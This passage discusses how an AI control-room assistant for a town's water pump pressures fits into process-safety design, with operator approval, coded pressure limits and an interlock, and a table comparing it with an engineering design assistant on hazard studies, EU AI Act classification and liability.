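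The control-room assistant recommends pump pressures for a town's drinking water, mainly to save electricity. Operators approve each change, and a separate interlock stops the pumps before the pipes can burst. The assistant is part of the ordinary control system, and the plant should not claim that it reduces risk. HSE advises designing control systems to prevent or verify operator commands that could trigger the protective system, so fixed code should block any pressure outside a tested range, even if an operator has approved it.

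| | Design assistant | Control-room assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main check on its advice | Independent recalculation before signing | Fixed limits, operator approval and a separate interlock |
| Place in the hazard study | None, if the recalculation is independent | A possible cause of demands on the interlock |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | Uncertain, because water supply is on the list |
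| Who answers for a mistake | The engineer who signs, or the employer | The company that runs the network |

The water company would be wise to prepare for the high-risk duties, since the classification is open to argument and a burst main can injure people. The assistant would clearly be high-risk if the company later removed a separate low-pressure alarm because the assistant had always detected leaks first. The assistant would then have a safety function, and the company would need to show that it has at least the integrity the alarm provided.
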